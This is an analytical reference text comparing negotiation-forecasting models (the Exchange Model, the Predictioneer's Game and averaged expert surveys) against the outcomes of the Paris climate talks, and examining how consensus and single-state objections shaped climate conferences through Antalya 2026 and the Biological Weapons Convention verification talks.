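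Suppose states A and B have equal power, and on two issues A wants 100 and B wants 0. A's salience is 80 on the first issue and 40 on the second, and B's is the reverse. The weighted mean is 67 on the first issue and 33 on the second. If B gives up the first issue and A the second, the results move to 100 and 0. Each state gains 33 points on the issue that matters more to it and loses 33 on the one that matters half as much. A third state, too weak to affect the averages, may want 0 on the first issue and 100 on the second. It loses 33 points on each, a side effect that modellers call an externality.

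In the actual model, partners move just far enough to give both the same gain. The program carries out the trades with the largest gains first, and only if neither partner has a better offer. Once two actors have traded, neither may make a later deal that harms the other. When no trades remain, the program recalculates the weighted means and starts another round. Each actor begins this round between its old position and the one it traded to, closer to the old one if it cares a lot about the issue. After ten rounds, positions hardly change. For Paris, the program found 129 possible trades in the first round and 1,330 over all ten. In one of them, the United States gave way to China on who should pay for climate aid, and China gave way on how far the duties of rich and poor countries should differ.

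This calculation does not account for vetoes and, like the weighted mean, always produces a number. The modellers look for possible vetoes afterwards by checking which actors refused to move and which lost more from other actors' trades than they gained from their own. They also estimate how much each actor wants an agreement, but the model does not use that estimate.

### How the Predictioneer's Game works

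Bueno de Mesquita's Predictioneer's Game has no trades between issues. It treats each issue separately and lets actors put pressure on each other. In every round each actor deals with every other, which makes 240 games for 16 actors, since each pair plays twice with a different actor moving first. Neither side knows whether the other prefers to negotiate or to coerce, or whether it would retaliate if coerced. A game between two actors runs like this:

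1. The first actor decides whether to propose that the second change its position, and by how much.
2. The second accepts or makes a counter-proposal. If the first proposed nothing, the second may open instead.
3. After a counter-proposal, the first offers a compromise or coerces the second, which imposes costs on it.
4. If the first offers a compromise, the second settles or coerces the first.
5. An actor that is coerced retaliates or gives in.

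Each actor also has a flexibility score. An actor with a score of 20 will listen to proposals up to 20 points from its current position. An actor with a score of 0 claims that it won't move, and the others have to judge whether it is bluffing. After every round, the actors update their beliefs about each other, and the program takes the weighted mean of their positions.

The program predicts that talks will end when the average actor expects to be worse off after another round. If there are veto players, it also predicts an end as soon as one of them prefers to stop. The forecast is the average of the weighted means from the round in which talks end, the round before it and the round after it. A veto player can therefore end the talks, but the forecast may still be stricter than anything that player would sign. A veto-player prediction would exclude any such text.

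### Thirteen issues at Paris

*Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016) tested both models and a survey of experts on the Paris talks. The team, which included Stokman, divided the talks into 13 issues, each with a scale from 0 to 100. They placed 16 countries and groups of countries on the scales, using 185 official submissions and statements, interviews with negotiators and their own knowledge. They also estimated each actor's salience, flexibility and influence.

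If Paris had failed, the Kyoto targets would have continued until 2020, but only for European countries and Australia. A veto-player prediction would need a score for the result of failure on each issue, which the study did not provide.

In September 2015 the team asked 104 experts to predict the outcomes, and 38 replied. A third were researchers and a quarter negotiators, and 82 percent came from Western Europe, the United States and similar countries. The team published the survey and the Exchange Model's forecasts in October and those of the Predictioneer's Game in November. The conference ran from 30 November to 12 December.

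Stokman and Thomson (2015), in *Forecasting the Paris 2015 UNFCCC Negotiations*, ran two versions of the Exchange Model. One let countries trade across all 13 issues, while the other let them trade only within three groups of related issues: finance, long-term emission goals, and everything else. For the 2016 comparison, the team reran both versions with its own influence scores instead of those from negotiators, so that both models in the comparison used the same inputs. The table shows these later forecasts.

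| Issue | Outcome | Experts' average | Exchange Model, all issues linked | Exchange Model, related issues linked | Predictioneer's Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different duties for rich and poor countries | 50 | 39 | 38 | 35 | 58 |
| Checks on emission cuts | 70 | 43 | 44 | 58 | 50 |
| Legal force of emission targets | 70 | 60 | 45 | 51 | 53 |
| Legal force of commitments to adapt to climate change | 50 | 44 | 79 | 79 | 60 |
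| Institutions for adaptation | 50 | 52 | 65 | 65 | 67 |
| Amount of climate finance | 20 | 17 | 60 | 41 | 55 |
| Who pays for climate finance | 20 | 33 | 39 | 21 | 27 |
| Finance reserved for adaptation | 40 | 30 | 53 | 68 | 66 |
| Loss and damage from climate change | 30 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Strengthening targets over time | 65 | 42 | 30 | 43 | 35 |
| Emissions goal for 2050 | 10 | 29 | 69 | 58 | 47 |
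| Emissions goal for 2100 | 80 | 33 | 91 | 86 | 85 |
| Advance review of national targets | 20 | 42 | 7 | 9 | 47 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | **14.92** | **24.38** | **18.62** | **19.54** |

The average of the 38 experts' forecasts came closest, with an error of 14.92 points. The individual forecasts missed by 20.75 points on average, about as much as the models. The study's main finding is that the averaged forecast beat the individual ones on all 13 issues. Only the size of that gain is informative. The error of an average can never be larger than the average of the individual errors, because misses in opposite directions cancel out. The averaged forecast's lead over the two better model versions was not statistically significant.

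Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argued that expertise consists of accumulated facts rather than a reliable way to turn them into predictions. The individual errors are consistent with that view, but the average of 38 experts' guesses was more accurate than his model.

The Exchange Model did better when it allowed trades only within groups of related issues, with forecasts closer to the outcome on nine issues, further away on two and equally close on two. Sprinz and colleagues take this as a sign that countries trade within subjects, perhaps because different ministries handle finance, the environment and foreign affairs. But they do not report the error of the weighted mean before any trades, so the study can't show whether allowing trades improved the forecasts.

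### A near hit and two large misses

The scale for the duties of rich and poor countries ran from 0, where each country decides its own share, to 100, where the 1992 climate convention's lists of countries determine who must do more. A score of 50 meant keeping the convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", applied in light of national circumstances. Russia started at 15 and Brazil at 80. The Predictioneer's Game forecast 58, and Stokman and Thomson's published forecast was 43. The agreement scored 50, so both forecasts were close to the actual compromise.

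On the scale for the amount of climate finance, 0 meant keeping an existing promise of $100 billion a year, 20 meant an unspecified increase, and 60 meant $300 billion. Governments agreed to an unspecified increase, or 20. Stokman and Thomson had forecast 77 with all issues linked and 68 with only the finance issues linked. The rerun with other influence scores lowered these forecasts to 60 and 41, a large change given that Sprinz and colleagues call the two sets of scores highly correlated.

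The Predictioneer's Game forecast 55 for finance, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75. In *Predicting Paris*, their report before the conference, Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita (2015) suspected that this might be too high, noting that all the industrialized countries remained below the interval and that some of those expected to pay might use a veto. The model had no way to lower its forecast to reflect this suspicion, whereas the experts were free to consider it, and their forecasts averaged 17.

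The largest error was on the emissions goal for 2050. With all issues linked, the Exchange Model forecast 69, roughly a 70 percent cut in emissions from 2010 levels. The agreement contains no percentage for 2050, and the team scored it at 10. Two major emitters, China and Brazil, had no clear position on this goal, so the average left them out. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita had declined to forecast the long-term goals before the conference because so much data was missing, and added those forecasts only for the later comparison.

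All the models did well on the goal for 2100, forecasting 85 to 91 when the result was 80. The experts' average forecast was 33, their largest error.

### Whether there would be a deal

Stokman and Thomson expected serious trouble on three issues: how duties should differ between countries, checks on emission cuts, and who pays. On each, at least two important actors refused to join the compromise. Stokman and Thomson were still cautiously optimistic about a deal. When the program allowed trades only within groups of issues, the number of troublesome issues rose to nine, and they warned that agreement would be far harder. This version later had the smallest error of any model, yet governments reached an agreement.

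In 2009, Stokman forecast no overall agreement because two of the seven issues were stuck. In 2015, an agreement still seemed possible with three of 13 issues stuck. The Exchange Model has no fixed rule for how many stuck issues mean failure. The experts' estimates of how much the United States wanted an agreement had also risen from 10 to 50, but the model does not use those estimates.

The Predictioneer's Game does predict when talks will end. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita thought that an agreement at the end of 2015 or shortly afterwards "may indeed be feasible", but that talks on loss and damage might run into 2016 or 2017, and those on the mechanism for strengthening targets well into 2017. The Paris talks settled both in December 2015. In late 2010, Bueno de Mesquita had told Scientific American that governments would probably never conclude a major treaty to cut greenhouse gases. The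 Paris Agreement proved him wrong on that, but its lack of binding national targets better fits his argument that universal treaties either ask for little change or lack credible enforcement.

The models also have no input for political momentum. Pashley's *‘Predictioneers’ forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory* quotes Håkon Sælen, a member of the Paris team, as saying that events can shift "the mood in the room" in ways the models can't capture. By then the American and Chinese governments had made climate announcements, and many countries had published national plans.

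### The test against a guess of 50

Sprinz and colleagues do not compare the models with a forecast that uses no information about positions. The simplest such forecast is 50 on every issue. Its figures below are this reference's own calculations from the outcomes in the table above. The last column leaves out the goals for 2050 and 2100, for which positions were missing.

| Forecast | Error on 13 issues | Error on 11 issues |
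|---|---|---|
| Average of 38 experts | 14.92 | 11.64 |
| Exchange Model, related issues linked | 18.62 | 17.10 |
| Always 50 | 18.85 | 15.9 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.54 | 18.02 |
| Individual experts | 20.75 | 21.45 |
| Exchange Model, all issues linked | 24.38 | 22.45 |

On all 13 issues, always guessing 50 did about as well as the better version of the Exchange Model. On the 11 issues, always guessing 50 beat every model, but not the averaged experts. The 18.02 for the Predictioneer's Game comes from Sprinz and colleagues. Their list of forecasts gives 19.3, which would not change the ranking.

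The Exchange Model forecasts published by Stokman and Thomson before the conference have similar errors on 13 issues, at 23.8 with all issues linked and 18.5 with only related issues linked. The later change in influence scores therefore affected individual forecasts more than the overall result.

The guess of 50 did well partly because of how the team scored the outcomes. They scored both the legal force of adaptation commitments and the institutions for adaptation at 50, although neither scale had a description at that point. The nearest described points were 40 and 60. Scoring the two outcomes there would leave the models' average errors unchanged but raise the error of the guess to 20.4 on 13 issues and 17.7 on 11. The better version of the Exchange Model would then have a lower error than the guess on both sets of issues.

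The scoring was uncertain. The team first asked 12 outside experts to place the results on the scales. Six did, and their answers ranged over more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues. The team then scored the outcomes itself, twice, with nearly identical results, but its members had also made the forecasts. Much of the difficulty came from the agreement itself. A member of a large delegation told the researchers that negotiators at a conference in Bonn in May 2016 spent much of their time working out what had been decided in Paris.

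The 13 issues also belong to a single agreement, so they are not independent tests. The guess of 50 was closer than the Predictioneer's Game on six issues, further away on six and equally close on one. It had the same record against the averaged experts, whose error was lower because they avoided large misses on finance and the 2050 goal. The data can't show that either model is better or worse than a guess of 50.

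Guessing 50 also relies on other people's knowledge, because the researchers built each scale from the options that negotiators had proposed. The middle of each scale was therefore already a plausible compromise. On a new subject, a forecaster would have to choose the ends of the scale as part of the forecast.

### The claim of 90 percent accuracy

Sprinz and colleagues write that the Predictioneer's Game and its predecessors predict outcomes accurately more than 90 percent of the time. They refer to hundreds of published applications and many confidential ones that outsiders can't check. The evaluation they cite, a 1996 article by James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett, can only support the claim for older versions because it appeared more than a decade before Bueno de Mesquita published the current model.

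Bueno de Mesquita gave ABC7 News two sources for the figure: a declassified study by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and academic evaluations of his published predictions. Mother Jones' *Running The Odds on Copenhagen* reports that the CIA also compared how often the model and the agency's own analysts hit the "bull's-eye". The magazine's interview notes that the method is controversial, and Grist mentions a well-known incorrect forecast that President Clinton's health plan would pass.

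A percentage of correct forecasts means little without a definition of "correct", and Sprinz and colleagues give none. At Paris, the Predictioneer's Game came within 10 points of the outcome on four of the 13 issues (31 percent), within 20 points on eight (62 percent) and within 30 on eleven (85 percent). Always guessing 50, which requires no knowledge of the negotiations, would have come within 30 points on twelve (92 percent).

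The model's own intervals offer a stricter test. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita published a 95 percent confidence interval for each of the 11 issues they forecast before Paris, and used these intervals to say which results were likely. Well-calibrated intervals would have contained about ten of the 11 outcomes, but these contained only three. Some outcomes fell just outside, such as checks on emission cuts, which ended at 70 when the interval stopped at 68. Others fell far outside, such as the mechanism for strengthening targets, which ended at 65, 20 points above the top of its interval.

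Yes-or-no forecasts can raise a success rate without showing much skill. Copenhagen counts as a correct forecast for Bueno de Mesquita, but observers without a model had also predicted failure. A model could correctly forecast 90 percent of such cases without giving much evidence of how well it predicts the terms of an agreement.

The experts' averaged forecast of the terms of the Paris Agreement was the most accurate. The Predictioneer's Game and the Exchange Model with related issues linked did about as well as a guess of 50, and the Exchange Model with all issues linked did worse. Forecasts from all three methods were published before the conference, but the Exchange Model's were recalculated afterwards.

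## Cancún 2010 to Antalya 2026: how climate conferences apply consensus

No government formally blocked the Paris agreement, so its forecasters did not need to ask what consensus meant. At other climate conferences, some governments objected in the final session, and the chair had to decide whether the objections counted. Chairs' decisions have varied from year to year, so a forecaster has to model how the chair treats objections as well as the written rule.

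### A convention without a voting rule

The UN climate convention of 1992 requires its members to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. They agreed on nearly all the rules for their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, but not on draft rule 42, which covers voting. One version would have let two thirds of the states voting decide substantive matters if efforts to reach consensus failed. Another would have required consensus for almost everything except decisions about money. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting, and because the rules needed consensus, no majority could override them. Every conference since has applied the draft rules without rule 42. Substantive decisions therefore need consensus, which the convention does not define.

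One state's objection normally blocks a decision in weapons talks, but climate chairs have been less strict. In Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of states including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan objected to the Copenhagen Accord, and the conference only "took note" of it. In Cancún a year later, only Bolivia objected. Its negotiator, Pablo Solón, argued that the emission pledges were far too weak. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not give one country a right of veto. She noted the objection and adopted the Cancún Agreements, although there was no consensus as the Law of the Sea Convention defines it.

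In Doha in 2012, Russia, backed by Ukraine and Belarus, tried to object to a package that extended the Kyoto Protocol to 2020 and restricted the use of spare emission allowances from the first period. Russia and Ukraine held a great many of these allowances. The Qatari chair, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah, adopted the package in a rapid series of gavel strokes and told Russia afterwards that the conference report would record its view. The following June, the same three states refused to approve the agenda of one of the convention's two permanent committees unless the committee discussed how the conferences make decisions, and it lost its entire two-week session.

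At Glasgow in 2021, an objection changed the text without stopping the deal. The draft called for a phase-out of unabated coal power, meaning coal burned without capturing the carbon. Goodfellow (2026) points out in *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table* that the adopted text calls for a "phasedown" and sets no deadline. India had asked for the change in the closing session. Several governments complained, but none was willing to block the whole package over one word.

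In the five-state example, the chair at 60 can safely offer a text at 20, which is 40 points from its favourite outcome. A text at 60 will draw an objection. If the chair can override the objection, it gets its favourite outcome. If not, the talks collapse and the outcome is 0, which is 60 points away. A chair who cares only about distance should offer the text at 60 when the chance of a successful override is better than one in three. A forecaster who treats the objector's veto as certain will predict 20 whatever that chance is.

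### Belém, November 2025

At Dubai in 2023, governments had called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". Two years later in Belém, the question was whether to adopt a roadmap for doing so. Nobody published a model forecast, so the scale and calculations here date from after the conference:

- 0: the conference weakens the Dubai commitment.
- 20: the Dubai commitment stands and the conference adds nothing to it.
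- 50: the new decision repeats the Dubai words.
- 100: the conference adopts a formal roadmap.

If the Belém talks had failed, the Dubai decision would have stayed in place, so the reversion point is 20.

Support for a fossil fuel phaseout plan at COP30 grew quickly in the first week of bargaining, and IISD's *COP 30 Outcome* puts the final number of backers at 88 countries. According to S&P Global, more than 80 countries opposed including language on it. Particle News' *COP30 ends with minimal deal as fossil fuel phaseout plan is dropped*, an aggregator's summary, names Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India among the opponents and says the European Union led the supporters' coalition. The United States sent no delegation.

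The Brazilian chair, André Corrêa do Lago, then released sections of text without the roadmap. At least 29 parties wrote to say that they would not support an outcome that left it out, according to The Global Observatory's *The Path to Transitioning away from Fossil Fuels after COP30* (2025), but they gave way. The final decision refers only to the "UAE Consensus", the name of the Dubai package, and does not mention fossil fuels, according to UN DESA's *Belém COP30 delivers climate finance boost and a pledge to plan*. Corrêa do Lago promised to draw up a roadmap under the presidency's own responsibility, and C2ES, an American climate think tank, lists this promise separately from the formal outcome. The result is 20 on the scale.

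To apply the models, suppose that 88 states were at 100, that 81 opposed any fossil-fuel wording, and that the other 27 would have been content to repeat the Dubai wording, at 50. The median is then 50. The opponents' ideal point could be between 0 and 20, since they had all accepted the Dubai text but may have wanted to drop it. With equal weights, the mean is 52 to 60. Lowering it to 20 would require giving each opponent nearly five times the weight of any other state, even if all the opponents were at 0.

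The veto-player prediction is 20, the same kind of deadlock as in the middle column of the five-state table, and it matches the result.

### Antalya, November 2026

The next conference, in Antalya, Turkey, took up the same dispute. Turkey held the presidency and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. The COP31 Presidency's *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026), from the first week, includes the view that a decision should not target specific sectors or energy sources. But the presidency did not name the states and warned that the list did not show how common each view was, so the summary gives a modeller almost no data for placing states on a scale.

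The later head counts appear to conflict. *The COP We Need #7* (2026), by Goodfellow, a campaigner for majority voting, cites a Reuters report that around 130 countries backed a proposal to name the transition away from fossil fuels and delete a reference to carbon capture. Chatterjee and Kung wrote *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' positions. Their sources named groups totalling more than 100 developing countries that did not support a roadmap. The convention has 197 states, so both figures can be right only if many governments would have accepted the proposed wording but not the roadmap.

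The chairs settled on wording that the oil exporters could accept. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from 2 a.m. on the last day, recalls the UAE Consensus "in its entirety" without naming fossil fuels. The final offer also included an aim to capture carbon on the scale of a billion tonnes by 2035, and a target for electricity to make up 35 percent of final energy use, with no requirement that the electricity be clean.

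The presidency tabled this as the Antalya Pact, and it failed. In the closing session the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize objected, according to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #6* (2026), and the chair did not override them. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) records that the conference still adopted many narrower decisions. It was the first conference since 2009 to end without an overarching agreement.

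| | Belém 2025 | Antalya 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 50 | 50 if 130 states wanted the words; 20 or less if 100 opposed them |
| Mean, equal weights | 52 to 60 | 33 to 40 with 130 supporters; 25 to 35 with 100 opponents |
| Veto players | 20 | 20 |
| **Result** | **20, in an adopted text** | **20, with no text** |

For Antalya, the supporters are at 50 because that is what the 130-country proposal asked for. On this scale, the veto-player model predicts two outcomes exactly, but these were easy to predict, since a forecast of no change would also have been exactly right.

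The model is less useful for predicting whether there would be a deal at all. Both texts recalled the Dubai decision by name, but only one passed. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the EU's refusal to the combination of silence on fossil fuels and the carbon-capture wording. If the EU and the islands saw that wording as a retreat from Dubai, the text lay below 20 for them and the model predicts their refusal. The Marshall Islands' negotiator gave carbon capture as the reason, but the secretary general of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC said that the text preserved the whole Dubai agreement, which would put it at 20. The model's prediction therefore depends on how the text is coded, and the coding was done after the result was known.

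Past conferences would also have been a poor guide to Antalya. From 2009 to 2025, one conference in 16 failed to reach an overall agreement. A forecaster who therefore gave Antalya a 94 percent chance of agreement would have a Brier score of 0.88 on that question, close to the worst possible score of 1. Forecasters who remembered the 29 parties' letter at Belém had reason to think that the supporters were bluffing again. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had said publicly the day before the conference ended that no deal was better than a bad one, as Heath, Karp and colleagues (2026) report in *How Chris Bowen blew his global climate moment*.

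The chairs misjudged this as well and offered a text outside the range that everyone would accept. Heath and colleagues write that the chairs shuttled between delegations without bringing them together, and showed many of them only fragments of the text before the last night. Negotiators from several regions told Volcovici and McFarlane (*Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal*, 2026) that Saudi officials had regular access to the presidency while a small island state's meeting was repeatedly cancelled. The Turkish presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment. Chatterjee and Kung blamed the EU for threatening to walk out over wording that many developing countries did not want. Bowen called the gap "unbridgeable". If that is right, better information would not have saved the pact.

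At both Belém and Antalya, the veto-player model correctly predicted no change on fossil fuels, while the mean was too high. The median was also too high at Belém and could not be determined at Antalya. All these predictions were calculated after the conferences.

### Which objectors hold a working veto

A state has a working veto if the chair will drop or change a text because that state objects. The formal rule gives one to every member. The record looks more selective:

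| Conference | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen 2009 | A handful of mostly small economies | Accord not adopted |
| Cancún 2010 | Bolivia | Overridden |
| Doha 2012 | Russia, with Ukraine and Belarus | Overridden |
| Glasgow 2021 | India, on coal | Text changed |
| Baku 2024 | India, on climate finance | Decision stood |
| Belém 2025, fossil fuels | More than 80 states | Roadmap dropped |
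| Belém 2025, adaptation | Panama, Uruguay and others | Decision stood |
| Antalya 2026 | The EU, the UK, Norway and four small states | Pact not adopted |

Economic weight explains the outcomes at Cancún and Antalya but little else. Small economies stopped the adoption of the Copenhagen Accord, while Russia and India lost in Doha and Baku. India is hard to explain with any theory based on the objector's identity, because it won on coal and lost on finance within three years.

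The number of allies an objector had fits the outcomes better. Bolivia was alone in Cancún and Russia had two partners, whereas the objectors at Antalya included the EU's 27 members. But India succeeded in Glasgow with few open supporters, and in Belém "several others" joined Panama and Uruguay without effect.

A third possibility is that chairs override states whose cooperation the deal can do without. Russia had already decided not to take a new Kyoto target, so the extension could go ahead without it. India was not among the countries expected to pay under the Baku finance goal. By contrast, a coal pledge without India, or a climate pact without the EU, would have been worth much less. If so, chairs are applying Underdal's narrower law, under which only indispensable states have a veto. But Sudan and Venezuela stopped the Copenhagen Accord from becoming a decision, even though it did not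 depend on their cooperation.

The timing of an objection also matters. In Baku, India protested that the chair had adopted the decision before letting it speak. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) reports that in Belém, Panama, Uruguay and others had raised their flags before the chair, Corrêa do Lago, adopted the adaptation decision. He suspended the session for more than an hour, said he had not known of their requests to speak, and told them the secretariat had confirmed that the decision stood. Once a decision has been adopted, undoing it requires consensus, so any party that supports the decision can block its reversal.

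Eight cases are too few to distinguish between the four explanations, and they are a biased sample. Most effective vetoes never reach the closing session, because a chair who expects a serious objection removes the wording first. The fossil-fuel opponents at Belém and Antalya did not have to object in public. Public objections tend to be the ones the chair did not foresee or expected to defeat. A forecaster is better off giving each likely objector a probability of prevailing than sorting states into those with a veto and those without.

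### Proposals for majority voting

Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011 to write a last-resort vote into the convention. The proposal is still on the agenda, and the Antalya conference put it on hold again, as Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need*. In a consultation there on 12 November, Tuvalu, supported by Monaco, asked to discuss the different voting options. The Environmental Integrity Group, which includes Mexico and Switzerland, proposed adopting the draft rules, including the voting rule. The Arab Group replied that consensus was the only way forward. Panama went furthest, demanding decisions by simple majority when consensus fails and threatening to object to any decision that did not reform the rules.

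A voting rule would not have guaranteed a roadmap. At Belém, a vote of 88 to 81 would have met a simple majority but fallen far short of two thirds. At Antalya, the proposal had about 130 backers, within a few votes of the 132 needed for two thirds if all 197 states voted. If Chatterjee and Kung's count is more accurate, it might have lost even under a simple majority rule. Governments might also declare different positions if their votes decided the outcome, since a state that now leaves Saudi Arabia to object would have to vote no itself.

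Supporters of a voting rule have one way round the oil exporters. They could try to add the rule to the convention itself, which three quarters of the states present and voting can amend when efforts at consensus fail. The amendment would take effect only after three quarters of the members had ratified it, and it would bind only those that had. Saudi Arabia could refuse to ratify it and insist that the old rule still applied to it.

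Defenders of consensus argue that outvoted states would not comply. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target and has no penalties, so a roadmap passed against the votes of Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India would not by itself reduce the oil and coal they produce. Russia's response to Doha suggests that a state that is overruled can also make the next meeting unworkable.

Consensus has not secured compliance either. The United States was never outvoted on the Paris Agreement, yet it has withdrawn twice. The oil exporters joined the consensus on the Dubai wording and then fought to keep it out of later texts. The objection is strongest for decisions that only work if the outvoted state acts, for example by cutting its fuel production. It is much weaker for decisions to create a fund, set reporting rules or start work on a roadmap that willing governments will follow.

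Antalya also had a separate agenda item on decision-making in the climate process. Governments reached no consensus on the item, so under the draft rules it automatically goes onto the agenda of the next conference, in November 2027.

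## The Biological Weapons Convention: the verification protocol of 2001 and the talks of 2022 to 2026

A lone objector has usually prevailed at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas chairs of climate conferences have adopted decisions over one. One government ended a six-year negotiation in 2001, and another halted a session on its last evening in 2024. Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on these meetings since 2006, explains in *Fifth Session closure* (2024) that the rules of procedure allow votes. Members have never held one, and most hesitate to do so because they could be in the minority next time.

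### A ban without inspectors

The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons, and nearly every state has joined. But it has no inspectors, no compulsory declarations and no permanent organization like the one that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

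Compliance is hard to check because the convention allows any microbe or machine for peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make anthrax, so an inspector learns little from finding one. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible.

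### The protocol talks, 1991 to 2001

In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts to study verification as a purely scientific and technical question. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 methods, from satellite images to site visits and sampling. They concluded that no single method would be enough but combinations could help. In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft a legally binding instrument. The group began work in January 1995, and the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired the negotiations.

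Its draft grew to hundreds of pages, with square brackets around the disputed phrases. In March 2001 Tóth circulated a "composite text" that replaced the brackets with his own compromises. Under this text, states would have to declare certain laboratories and plants. A new organization would visit randomly chosen declared sites, investigate suspected breaches and promote cooperation on peaceful biology.

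When the group met in July, dozens of states were ready to finish the talks on the basis of this text. On 25 July the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it, even with amendments. He argued that the measures would not catch cheating states and would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The session ended in August without an agreed report.

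The group worked by consensus, so this refusal stopped it. Guthrie (2025) recalls in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* that some delegations wanted to carry on regardless. On the last afternoon of the Fifth Review Conference, in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. Tóth, who was presiding, suspended the conference for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, governments settled for annual meetings on less contentious subjects, and the Ad Hoc Group has not met since.

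### The same forecast in 1999 and in 2001

Nobody published a spatial forecast of these talks. The following scale and placements are this reference's own rough reading of the positions governments took before July 2001:

- 0: the convention as it stands, which is also the reversion point.
- 30: compulsory declarations, and investigations of suspected breaches.
- 60: Tóth's text, which adds visits to randomly chosen sites and a permanent organization.
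- 100: routine inspections like those for chemical weapons.

| Actor | Position before July 2001 | 1999 | June 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Declarations, regular visits, investigations | 80 | 80 |
| South Africa | Strong checks together with cooperation | 70 | 70 |
| Japan | Checks that protect industry | 50 | 50 |
| Iran | Checks in return for fewer export restrictions | 50 | 50 |
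| Russia | Checks based on agreed lists of agents and quantities | 40 | 40 |
| China | Declarations and investigations, few random visits | 30 | 30 |
| United States | Declarations and investigations, no random visits; from 2001, no protocol | 30 | 0 |

In January 1998 President Clinton publicly called for an international inspection system, although his administration opposed random visits. In May 2001, four months after George W. Bush took office, newspapers reported that officials reviewing Tóth's text had advised against it. A forecaster could therefore have moved the American position to 0 two months before Mahley spoke.

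| Prediction | 1999 | June 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 50 | 50 |
| Mean, equal weights | 50 | 46 |
| Mean, United States weighted five times | 43 | 29 |
| Veto players | Anything up to 60 | 0 |
| **Result** | | **0** |

The change of government doesn't move the median, because the United States was already below the middle. It moves the mean, but too little. To bring the mean within five points of the result, a modeller would have to give the United States 58 times the weight of any other actor. The veto-player range shrinks from 60 points to zero.

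Tóth's text lies exactly at the upper edge of the 1999 range. If the American ideal point had been 28 instead of 30, the cap would have been 56 and the text would have failed. A Democratic victory in 2000 might therefore not have saved the protocol. The protocol would also have needed the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and in October 1999 the Senate had rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48.

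A careful forecaster in 1999 would have accounted for the coming presidential election. If the presidency had an even chance of changing party, and a Republican administration had a 60 percent chance of refusing any protocol, the election alone created a 30 percent risk of failure. Because the talks failed, a forecast of 70 percent for agreement would have had a Brier score of 0.49, while a forecaster who treated the American position as fixed and said 95 percent would have had a worse score of 0.90. The Ad Hoc Group's talks lasted six and a half years and spanned two presidential elections, so a forecaster could not safely assume that positions recorded at the start would last.

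If the other six actors had gone ahead without the United States, China's position would have limited their agreement to 60, just enough for Tóth's text. They chose not to go ahead, presumably because inspections that left out the American biotechnology industry, the largest, were worth little to them. In Underdal's terms, they treated the United States as indispensable.

The veto-player model predicted the 2001 outcome correctly when it used the new administration's position, but was too optimistic when it used the old one. The median and both means were wrong with either position. All these predictions were made after the event.

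### The Working Group, 2022 to 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group with 60 working days over four years. The group, which decides by consensus, was to recommend measures on seven subjects, including verification, and ways to establish two new bodies. One would review developments in science and technology, and the other would promote cooperation under Article X, which promises members access to biology for peaceful purposes.

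The draft report is far less ambitious than the 2001 protocol. It contains no verification system and proposes only a further group that would meet 20 days a year to work on one. Guthrie's *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) outlines a timetable in which the 2027 review conference would set up the group, the next review conference would consider its results, and substantive negotiations might follow. Even if the 2026 talks succeeded completely, the world would remain at 0 on the scale above into the 2030s.

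In December 2024 the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, tried to get the two bodies started early through a special conference. Consultations halted late on the evening before the last day, when Russia held that the group had to finish its other subjects first, as Guthrie (2024) reports in *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations*. The next morning Meyer told the delegates that he had "thought the devil was confined to the details" but now saw it was in the room. The session closed without even a procedural report. The yearbook of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records only that "One State party objected".

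A model based on public statements would not have predicted this. That same month the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) was promoting its own proposals for verification and for investigating alleged breaches. Russia's stated position went further than the convention does, so every model, including the veto-player model, would have predicted that it would accept. Guthrie thought Russia was using procedural objections to prevent discussion of substance, and saw no clear sign of what Russia or Iran, the other frequent objector, really wanted.

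The December 2025 session also failed, but more slowly. Delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft when time ran out, partly because Iran kept reopening points on which no other delegation agreed with it. The annual meeting of all members, scheduled for three days, ended on its first day, 15 December. Russia had raised the same procedural objections as in the two previous years, according to Guthrie's *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

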